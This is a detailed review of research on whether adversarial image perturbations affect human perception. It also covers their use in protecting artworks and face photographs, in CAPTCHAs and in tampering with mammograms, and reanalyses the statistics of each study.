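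Each design rules out an explanation that another leaves open. When both versions show a cat, the question is natural, but the noise might make one version look more cat-like just by sharpening it. Adding the noise to one version and its mirror image to the other gives both the same amount of noise. Mirroring is a stricter control than turning the noise upside down, because the left and right halves of a photograph usually resemble each other more than the top and bottom do. The version with the unmirrored noise still looked more distorted, but a separate control experiment indicated that this wasn't why people picked it.

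The design with two targets gives the best evidence that the direction of the noise matters. Participants were asked both questions about the same pair of pictures, and their choice shifted with the question. Someone who always preferred the sharper or the noisier picture would have given the same answer both times. The drawback is that it is odd to ask which of two photographs of an omelette looks more like a cat, and people may interpret the question in different ways.

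### How small the effect is at 2 levels

The bias appeared in all three designs even at the smallest noise budget, 2 levels. With two targets, participants chose the predicted picture 52% of the time. If they followed the noise in some choices and guessed in the rest, the noise determined about 4% of their choices, since 4% plus half of the remaining 96% is 52%. A network that was not used to make the noise chose the predicted picture 85.3% of the time, so by the same reasoning the noise determined about 71% of its choices.

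The bias grew with the noise budget. If the average over all four budgets was about 56%, the three larger budgets must have averaged about 57%, so even at those budgets most choices were close to guesses.

A small study could easily miss an effect of two percentage points. If the experimenters divided the questions evenly, each participant answered about 24 per budget. At 52%, a typical person would make 12.5 predicted choices out of 24 instead of 12, which is too small a difference to detect in one person. But all 389 participants together made about 9,300 choices at each budget, and the average over that many choices would typically differ from 50% by only half a point by chance.

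People still saw the original subject clearly. When Veerabadran and colleagues showed participants single altered pictures and asked what they were, the participants made relatively few errors, even at 16 levels. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) explain in a plain-language account, *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, that neither picture in a pair looks anything like a cat and that participants typically felt their choice was arbitrary. That fits Nartker and colleagues' finding that people who deny seeing something can still score above chance when forced to choose.

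It is less certain whether participants noticed the noise. Surveys found that people miss most noise of 1 or 2 levels, but the surveys didn't use these pictures or let people compare two noisy versions. Veerabadran and colleagues found no sign that more conspicuous noise had a stronger effect. However, they measured conspicuousness with a version of SSIM, whose basic form fitted people's thresholds very poorly in Sen and colleagues' experiment.

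Elsayed and colleagues suggested in 2018 that a brief glimpse leaves no time for feedback from later stages of visual processing to earlier ones, so the brain works more like an ordinary network. These results complicate that explanation, because if feedback completely removed the influence of the noise, people with unlimited time should have shown no bias. Feedback may still be why people name the subject correctly.

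Both teams suggest that someone might be able to use such noise to make a politician's photograph look more or less trustworthy, but neither tested this. In their experiments, people had to choose which of two nearly identical pictures looked more like a particular animal or object, a choice people rarely face outside a laboratory.

### Which models produce more persuasive noise

Veerabadran and colleagues also compared noise from two types of network. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across a picture and combines the results step by step. A self-attention network divides a picture into patches and relates every patch to every other from the start. The two types were almost equally accurate on ImageNet, at 86.3% and 86.6%.

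When the experimenters repeated the two-target design with each type of network, people made the predicted choice 51.5% of the time for convolutional networks and 52.5% for self-attention networks, a difference that could be due to chance. A more sensitive test compared the two types directly. Another 396 people saw two versions of a photograph, one altered by each type of network, both towards the same category and with a budget of 16 levels. They chose the self-attention version as looking more like that category 60% to 63% of the time.

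The likely reason is that noise from the self-attention networks contains more edges, and people rely heavily on shape. Elsayed and colleagues noticed by eye that their noise often broke up or strengthened the edges of objects. In the 2023 comparison, people more often preferred the picture whose noise had stronger edges, but the correlation was only 0.16, so edges explain little of the choice within any given pair. The networks also differed in ways other than their use of shape.

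The retinal layer was not essential in the later work, where adding it produced no reliably strong increase in the bias. Elsayed and colleagues had suspected in 2018 that the layer was important, after comparing versions of a single cat picture with and without it.

### Predicting the machine's label

A separate group of experiments tested whether people can work out what label a network gave a picture. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, ran eight experiments with a total of 1,800 people. They told participants about a machine that sometimes gives surprising answers, and asked them to "think like a machine" and pick the label it had given. In one experiment they didn't mention a machine and just asked, "What is this?"

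Five of the eight experiments used "fooling images", which are abstract patterns or coloured static, not altered photographs, that a network confidently labels as a familiar object, such as a bagel. The other three used digits altered by the saliency-map attack, photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, and computer-drawn objects with a misleading texture.

Zhou and Firestone mainly reported the share of participants who agreed with the machine more often than chance. In a critical reply, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, calculated how often participants agreed with it on average:

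| Pictures | Answers offered | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns, machine's label or a random one | 2 | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, machine's first or second choice | 2 | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, all labels | 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Abstract patterns, "What is this?" | 48 | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Coloured static | 8 | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
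| Altered digits | 9 | 89% | 16% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with noise in a corner | 2 | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Objects with a misleading texture | 2 | 83% | 60% | 50% |

The two measures can differ greatly. In the tests with 48 pictures and 48 labels, guessing gives one match on average, so Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as above chance, along with half of those who had exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues point out that about 45% of blindfolded participants would count as above chance by this rule. In the two tests, 88% and 90% of participants did, so the agreement was not just luck. But none of the 335 participants agreed with the machine on even half the pictures.

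After correcting for lucky guesses, how often people identified the machine's label depends heavily on how many labels they could choose from. With two labels, 74% agreement means that people identified the machine's label for about 48% of the pictures and guessed the rest. With 48 labels, the corrected figure for the same pictures is only 8%. People could often tell that a golden blob looked more like a bagel than like a randomly chosen object, but they seldom picked "bagel" from the full list of labels.

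The blog post *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* applied a stricter version of the original measure, counting a participant only if the 95% confidence interval for their score lay entirely above chance. This lowered the share of participants counted in the first experiment from 98% to 81.2%.

### Five experiments on where the agreement comes from

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were matching superficial features, such as a colour or a curve, to whichever label happened to fit. They tested this idea with five experiments on fooling images:

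- **Harder alternatives.** One picture contains a glowing orange curve, which a network labels a volcano. Participants had to choose between "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which might include such a curve. Over ten pictures with similarly matched labels, agreement was 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. With random alternatives it was 49.8%.
- **Different pictures for the same label.** Agreement was well above chance for the picture of each category that other people had judged most typical, and below chance for the least typical. The network was equally confident about both.
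- **Different ways of making the pictures.** With ten answers to choose from, agreement averaged 26% for pictures made to fool ImageNet networks. It fell to chance for noise-like pictures made to fool a digit classifier.
- **New static.** Participants chose which of three pictures of coloured static best matched a category. They were at chance overall, and not one picture did significantly better than chance.
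- **Pictures that fool many networks.** Even when at least nine of ten networks gave a picture the same label, people agreed with them less often than chance if the alternatives shared its visible features. With random alternatives they were again above chance.

Dujmović and colleagues picked the competing labels by eye to be tempting, so 28.5% isn't a typical level of agreement either. Zhou and Firestone had tried to make the choice harder less subjectively, by offering the network's second choice as the alternative, and found 62% agreement. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the network was usually more than 99% confident in its first choice, so its second may not be the label people find most tempting. People's agreement with the network also depended heavily on which few labels they saw, whereas the network kept its answer with all 1,000 ImageNet labels available.

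Some agreement therefore exists, but it is too weak and variable to show that people and networks recognise objects in the same way.

### Guessing a label is different from seeing the object

The test with altered digits shows most clearly why correctly guessing the machine's answer doesn't mean the noise changed what someone saw. The digits came from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, whose participants could usually still read them. Zhou and Firestone asked participants which digit, other than the one they saw, the machine had reported. Someone can see a 4, notice a few stray white pixels near the top, and work out that a machine might call it a 7. Participants matched the machine only 16% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing.

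The photographs with noise in a corner raise the same problem, because the noise sometimes looks like a small version of the object the network predicts. A participant can see a train, spot something like a milk can in the corner, and answer "milk can" without having misread the picture.

Zhou and Firestone accept much of this. They doubt that participants truly recognised most of the pictures. They also distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing. For example, a cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. They argue that a network can't make this distinction because it has to output the best label from its list.

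They also consider the "What is this?" result evidence that people were doing more than guessing how a machine would answer, because agreement was almost the same as when they asked for the machine's answer (10.0% and 10.1%). But an abstract pattern has no real subject, so people may have made the same kind of guess under both instructions. They had to choose from 48 labels and could not decline to answer. Borji included a "cannot tell" button in a recognition test to separate lucky guesses from real recognition.

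Veerabadran and colleagues also asked about resemblance, in this case how cat-like images were, so a bias in the answers doesn't mean that anyone saw a cat. The main difference between the two kinds of experiment is that the features in the corner patches and abstract patterns were easy to see and reason about, whereas noise of 2 levels has very little in it that a person could describe.

Zhou and Firestone didn't test faint noise over a whole photograph. They doubted that people could see a gibbon in the famous panda picture, even in a forced choice. But they conjectured that people will tend to see a likeness to the target if the noise is visible, it fools many models, and those models recognise ordinary pictures as well as people do. The pictures that fooled at least nine of ten networks are evidence against this conjecture, but not decisive evidence, because some of those networks, such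 as AlexNet, are much less accurate than people.

### Features that appear when perturbations are combined

If noise can influence people, it presumably contains something that human vision responds to. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) looked for this by averaging perturbations from many networks. They reasoned that each network adds its own random-looking clutter to a perturbation and captures only some of the picture's important features. Averaging should cancel the clutter and combine the features.

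Menn and colleagues took 200 ImageNet photographs, ten from each of 20 classes, and attacked 270 networks with ten slightly different copies of each photograph. This gave 2,700 perturbations per photograph, which they averaged into one and rescaled so that people could see it. Twelve people looked at each set of 50 averaged perturbations, without the photographs, and chose one of the 20 class names for each. After dropping the highest and lowest scores in each set, the researchers found that people were correct 80.7% of the time on average, compared with 5% for guessing.

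"Correct" here means the original subject of the photograph, not the wrong label the attack produced. The averaged perturbation for a shark showed the outline of a shark with its brightness reversed. Adding it to the photograph lowers the contrast of the shark's features, so the attack works partly by making the subject fainter. The result is therefore not evidence that people see the wrong label in the noise.

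Attacks that aim at a chosen label had different effects. When Menn and colleagues altered a hen towards "cock", the averaged noise made its crest larger and redder, and a Siamese cat altered towards "tiger" gained stripes and orange fur. They presented these changes as examples and did not test them on people. For unrelated categories, such as a car and a snake, the networks' changes tended to cancel out because there are many ways to turn one into the other.

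These findings may explain why the orientation of the noise mattered in the experiments with flipped and mirrored noise, because a faded outline works only if it lies exactly over the subject. They may also explain why Elsayed and colleagues needed several networks. In the one cat picture they examined, the cat looked less like a dog as they reduced the number of networks from ten.

That limits what the laboratory results imply about minimum-norm noise. A minimum-norm attack usually targets one network and stops just past its decision boundary. Menn and colleagues describe perturbations from a single network as looking like noise, and another network identified the original subject from them only 4.5% to 5.5% of the time, about chance. With averaged perturbations, it did so 38% to 56% of the time. Veerabadran and colleagues used the combined scores of six networks, a fixed budget, and noise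 that still worked when the picture was rotated, resized or shifted. Their smallest budget, 2 levels, is about twice the average L-infinity norm that Carlini and Wagner needed on ImageNet. The smallest perturbation for one ordinary network would probably sway people less than 52%, if at all.

### Brain responses without errors

Noise could also affect the brain without changing what people say. *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks* (Han, Yoon and colleagues, 2019) scanned the brains of 14 people while they looked at 48 pictures for 300 milliseconds each. The pictures were clean, altered by PGD, altered by a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, or covered in random noise. Participants pressed a button whenever two pictures in a row both showed something animate (faces of people and animals) or both showed something inanimate (natural and artificial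 objects).

| Pictures | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Clean | 97.5% |
| PGD noise | 97.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner noise | 96.6% |
| Random noise | 99.2% |

Neither these differences nor the differences in reaction time were statistically significant. Han and colleagues also used brain scans to measure, for each condition, how dissimilar the brain's responses were to every pair of pictures. They compared this pattern with the pattern inside a network given the clean pictures. In several visual areas, the two patterns matched significantly when people looked at the adversarial pictures, but not when they looked at clean pictures or random noise.

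Han and colleagues conclude that the visual system may register adversarial noise differently without an effect on what people perceive. The evidence that it registers the noise differently is weak. One would expect people's responses to clean pictures to match the network's responses to the same pictures best, but that match wasn't significant. Han and colleagues also describe the brain data as noisy.

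The button task was too easy to rule out a small influence on perception. Both attacks targeted the label "gibbon", an animate category, so participants would still answer correctly if an animal face looked slightly more like a gibbon. They also saw each of the 48 pictures eight times, twice per condition, and could remember what it showed. With accuracy near 97% and only 14 people, a bias of two percentage points would have gone unnoticed.

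The noise wasn't minimal either. Han and colleagues allowed changes of up to 48 levels, and their version of the Carlini-Wagner attack minimised only the penalty for keeping the right label, not the size of the noise.

More recently, *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) applied small perturbations to computer models of the brain's responses, fitted to existing scans of areas that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. A pilot experiment indicated that people couldn't detect noise of the size used in most of its tests. The paper treats the effect of such targeted noise on real brain responses as unknown, so its results are predictions that still need to be checked in a scanner.

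### The lack of independent replications

No independent team appears to have repeated the 2018 or 2023 behavioural experiments in 2025 or 2026. The two papers share several authors, and the first experiment in the later paper is the 2018 experiment, so the finding at 2 levels comes from one team. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* also uses networks to steer people's answers, but its pictures are ambiguous to begin with, on the border between a bird and a monkey or a frog and a turtle.

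Gaziv and colleagues come closest to an independent check. They found that noise from an ordinary network had almost no effect when people chose which of nine categories an image belonged to, even at an L2 norm of 30. This doesn't contradict the 2023 result, because seeing a dog clearly is enough to name it but doesn't help people choose between two copies of the same photograph.

A direct test of minimum-norm noise would have to be large. If the noise shifted choices from 50% to 51%, experimenters would need about 22,500 answers for the shift to be three times the standard error. That would take about 235 people answering 96 questions each.

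## Trials with artworks, CAPTCHAs and medical scans

People also make adversarial changes to pictures for practical reasons. Artists use them to stop image generators from imitating their work. Websites could use them in CAPTCHAs, the tests that tell human visitors from programs, and a fraudster could use them to make a hospital's software misread a scan. The requirements differ:

| Use | Must people miss the change? | Must the original subject stay recognisable? |
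|---|---|---|
| Protecting artworks and personal photographs | Preferably, but owners may accept visible noise | Yes |
| CAPTCHAs | No | Yes, or human visitors fail the test |
| Faint noise on a medical scan | Yes | No, and it helps the doctor notice that the software is wrong |
| Inserting or removing signs of disease | Yes | No, since the change is meant to alter what the scan shows |

### How much noise artists accept

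Anyone can train an image generator further on about 20 works by one artist, after which it imitates that artist's style. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023), in *Glaze*, describe a free tool that artists run on their pictures before posting them. Glaze works in three steps:

1. It picks a style that differs clearly from the artist's own, such as Van Gogh's.
2. It redraws the picture x in that style, which gives a version x_T with the same content.
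3. It searches for a perturbation δ that gives the original the same features as the redrawn version, by minimising ‖Φ(x_T) − Φ(x + δ)‖² + α × max(LPIPS − p, 0).

Here Φ computes a picture's features, LPIPS is the distance between the altered picture and the original, p is the budget and α sets the weight of the penalty. A generator trained on the altered pictures learns a mixture of the two styles. Glaze is a fixed-budget method because the penalty is zero anywhere within the budget, although Shan and colleagues call the perturbation minimal.

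They surveyed 1,156 artists, whom they reached through professional organisations and artists' own networks. Nearly all worked as artists full-time, part-time or freelance, and about three fifths had at most five years' experience. Each artist saw three pairs of original and altered artworks and said whether they would post the altered version on their own website. Artists also compared imitations with the original artist's work and rated how well Glaze had prevented the imitation:

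| LPIPS budget | Willing to post the altered picture | Rated the protection successful |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no noise) | – | 4.6% |
| 0.03 | 94.3% | – |
| 0.05 | over 92% | 93.3% |
| 0.1 | – | 95.9% |
| 0.2 | about 33% | 96.1% |

Raising the budget from 0.05 to 0.2 improved protection by less than three percentage points but reduced willingness to post by about 60 points. Shan and colleagues therefore used 0.05 in their other tests.

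The survey measured whether artists would tolerate the noise, not whether they noticed it. A third of them accepted noise at 0.2, which Shan and colleagues describe as clearly visible. Many explained that losing their style to a machine would be worse, and that they already posted pictures with watermarks or at low resolution. So the 92% who accepted noise at 0.05 may include many who saw it and didn't mind. The artists also had a strong reason to accept some damage, since 97% of those surveyed expected AI imitation to make some artists' jobs less secure. People who only want to look at the pictures might be less tolerant.

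### Face photographs at 4, 8 and 16 levels

*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* applies the same idea to photographs of faces, to stop others from generating fake pictures of a person. At each noise budget, 26 volunteers each compared 30 pairs of an original and its altered version, giving 780 answers. They could answer "first", "second" or "both images are the same".

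The last column gives an automatic score for pictures that a generator produced after training on the protected photographs. A higher score means worse pictures and so better protection. Without noise, the score was 21.3.

| L-infinity budget | Wrong answers | Right answers | Damage to the generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 levels | 65% | 35% | 29.1 |
| 8 levels | 39.2% | 60.8% | 37.7 |
| 16 levels | 11.7% | 88.3% | 46.1 |

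The paper concludes that noise of 4 levels is indistinguishable, because volunteers answered correctly for 35% of the pairs, close to the 33% expected from random guessing among three answers. But volunteers who saw no difference had no reason to guess, since they could honestly answer "the same", which was always wrong. If they all gave that answer, the volunteers must have seen the noise in 35% of the pairs.

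The paper also cites a negative z-score at 4 levels, but this only means that fewer than half of the answers were right. It would help to know how often volunteers picked the clean photograph as the altered one, because if they did so about as often as they picked the altered one, they were guessing. The paper reports only the total error rate.

At 16 levels the result is clear, since neither guessing nor answering "the same" could produce 88% right answers. By this score, the protection keeps improving well past the point where most people can see the noise, so the owner of a photograph faces a harder choice than the artists in the Glaze survey.

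### How long the protection lasts

Someone who copies a protected picture can try to clean it before training a generator on it. Shan and colleagues tested several such countermeasures, and artists still judged the protection successful in at least 85% of their ratings. But the researchers warned that a future method might defeat Glaze and expose pictures that artists had already posted.

A year later, *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) reported that imitation still succeeded against Glaze and a similar tool, Mist, including the 2.0 versions of both. The most successful methods used only techniques that predated the protections. The study covered ten artists, too few to show much about how vulnerability differs between artists. *LightShed* (2025) describes a program that detects and removes the noise added by several protection tools, including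 Glaze and Nightshade. It recognised 99.98% of the pictures altered by Nightshade and flagged no clean ones. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, defeated six protection schemes in eight case studies and found that protections become easier to remove as general image models improve.

Defenders have responded with more robust noise. According to Glaze's website, *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, version 2.1 included changes to resist a new attack, and version 2.2 is available. *BlurGuard* (2025) presents noise that looks more natural and survives existing cleaning methods better, even when the attacker can choose the strongest of them. Such improvements help only with pictures the artist hasn't posted yet, because the artist can't update copies that other people have saved.

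The face-photograph paper describes its protection as still effective after cleaning, but one cleaning method reversed about half of the effect. The paper's measure of similarity between the generated pictures and the real person was 83.1 without protection and 71.9 with it, and it rose back to 77.6 after that cleaning. The cleaning also degraded the photographs, so some of the remaining loss of similarity may not be due to the protective noise.

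Protection also varies between pictures. In *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested six protection methods on 300 artworks, at strengths from 2 to 18 brightness levels. They counted an artwork as protected if it reached a score at which human raters judged that about half of the imitations had failed. When they used one method and strength for every artwork, with an average LPIPS distance of 0.15, 17.8% of the artworks fell short of that score on one measure of style, as did 48.4% of the quarter that were hardest to protect. When they chose the method and strength separately for each artwork, with the same average LPIPS distance, the figures fell to 3.8% and 3.0%.

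A single budget therefore puts needless noise on some pictures and leaves others unprotected. An average LPIPS distance of 0.15 is also three times the budget that over 92% of artists accepted in the Glaze survey, although the two papers may have computed LPIPS slightly differently. Even when choosing the strength for each picture, Kang and colleagues found no setting that protected many of the artworks against strong cleaning, and their tool can only warn the artist beforehand.

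### CAPTCHAs with visible noise

A CAPTCHA designer can use much stronger noise, because visitors know they are taking a test and only have to recognise the subject. Osadchy, Hernandez-Castro and colleagues (2017), in *No Bot Expects the DeepCAPTCHA!*, built a system that shows one altered photograph above a set of small, unaltered ones. The visitor clicks the small one showing the same kind of thing.

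Minimum noise would be a poor choice for CAPTCHAs because a program could remove it with an image filter. A simple filter restored the right label for 61% of pictures altered by the one-step gradient method. Osadchy and colleagues therefore repeatedly strengthened the noise until the network gave a wrong label even after filtering. They acknowledge that this noise is more noticeable than that from earlier methods.

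They tested it on 472 people from a website for small paid tasks, each of whom solved ten challenges:

| Answers to choose from | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 89.2% | 6.0 seconds |
| 12 | 86.7% | 7.7 seconds |
| 16 | 80.0% | 8.4 seconds |
| 20 | 74.4% | 9.7 seconds |

Lucky guesses explain little of the fall in accuracy. After correcting for guessing, people recognised the right answer in about 88% of challenges with 8 answers and 73% with 20. The noise was made the same way in both, so the extra errors probably came from searching through more pictures, some of which may have looked alike. The noise may have caused some of the other errors, but Osadchy and colleagues report no results for clean photographs, so it is unclear how many. They also removed sessions in which people got at most one answer in ten right, which raises the averages slightly.

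They recommend two challenges in a row with 12 answers each. A program that guesses at random would pass 1 time in 144, or 0.7%, well under their limit of 1.5%. A person would pass 0.867 × 0.867 = 75% of the time, which just meets their target but means a quarter of genuine visitors would have to try again. The average time of 15.3 seconds is slightly over their limit of 15.

The noise harmed the networks of the time far more than it harmed people. Three networks that Osadchy and colleagues had not used to make the noise labelled 56% to 61% of the clean photographs correctly, but at most 0.1% of the altered ones. Their scores aren't directly comparable with people's, because the networks had to choose among 1,000 labels and people among at most 20 pictures, but the networks' accuracy clearly fell sharply. *A blessing in disguise* (2019) also reports that adversarial noise hampers algorithms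 much more than people, and proposes CAPTCHAs based on this difference.

These results don't show that noise would stop a current model. The networks in the 2017 test date from 2014 or earlier. In the later survey of altered CIFAR-10 pictures, GPT-4 did worse than people, but the gap was far smaller than a CAPTCHA needs. However, that noise was designed to fool a different model, and GPT-4 is now old. Image models are also getting better at removing protective noise, so a program could clean the picture before answering.

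A CAPTCHA designer has one advantage over an artist because the noise has to work only for the few seconds of the test, and the website can switch to new noise when programs can overcome the old noise.

### Mammograms with inserted or removed cancers

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) changed the medical content of breast X-rays in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*. They trained a generative adversarial network, in which one network alters pictures while another tries to tell the altered pictures from real ones. It inserted signs of cancer into healthy mammograms and removed them from mammograms of patients with cancer.

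Zhou and colleagues searched for a convincing picture of the opposite diagnosis rather than the smallest change that would mislead the software, so their images are not minimum-noise examples. They chose this approach because they expect a radiologist to catch ordinary adversarial noise easily. If the software reports cancer in a scan that still looks healthy, the mismatch reveals the attack.

The diagnostic software changed its answer on 251 (69%) of the 363 scans it had classified correctly. It missed the cancer in 42 of 44 scans after the network removed signs of it, and reported cancer in 209 of 319 healthy scans after the network inserted them. Like the redrawn digits that fooled both people and networks, the altered scans may no longer match their original labels, so the software's new answers can be reasonable.

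Five specialists in breast imaging then judged whether mammograms were real, without making a diagnosis. They first saw 436 scans, half of them altered. For training, they studied 100 examples that showed a real scan, its altered version and the difference between the two. They then judged 440 new scans, again half of them altered. The table gives the results before and after training:

| Radiologist's experience | Altered scans spotted | Real scans judged real | Correct overall |
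|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% → 30% | 94% → 85% | 61% → 58% |
| 13 years | 51% → 65% | 65% → 49% | 58% → 57% |
| 12 years | 35% → 51% | 100% → 97% | 67% → 75% |
| 7 years | 71% → 70% | 94% → 95% | 82% → 82% |
| Under 1 year | 44% → 27% | 61% → 65% | 53% → 46% |

Before training, the radiologists spotted 46% of the altered scans on average, and experience did not predict who did best. Average accuracy was 64% both before and after training, though Zhou and colleagues consider the training promising. Only the radiologist with 12 years' experience clearly improved. The one with 13 years spotted more altered scans but also rejected more real ones, so d′, which measures the ability to tell the two apart, stayed at about 0.4.

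The radiologists were highly suspicious even when no scans had been altered. In an earlier session, they judged 100 mammograms without knowing that all were real, and three of the five accepted only 53% to 60% as real. This may be because Zhou and colleagues had reduced the resolution of every scan, so even real ones looked different from those in a clinic. However, the radiologists had first seen 100 real scans at that resolution.

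Radiologists in a hospital would probably spot fewer forgeries, because nobody would normally tell them to look for any. But they would have the patient's history and earlier scans, which could expose a tumour that had appeared or vanished implausibly. Because the radiologists in the study made no diagnoses, it doesn't show how often they would have taken an inserted cancer for a real one or missed a removed one.
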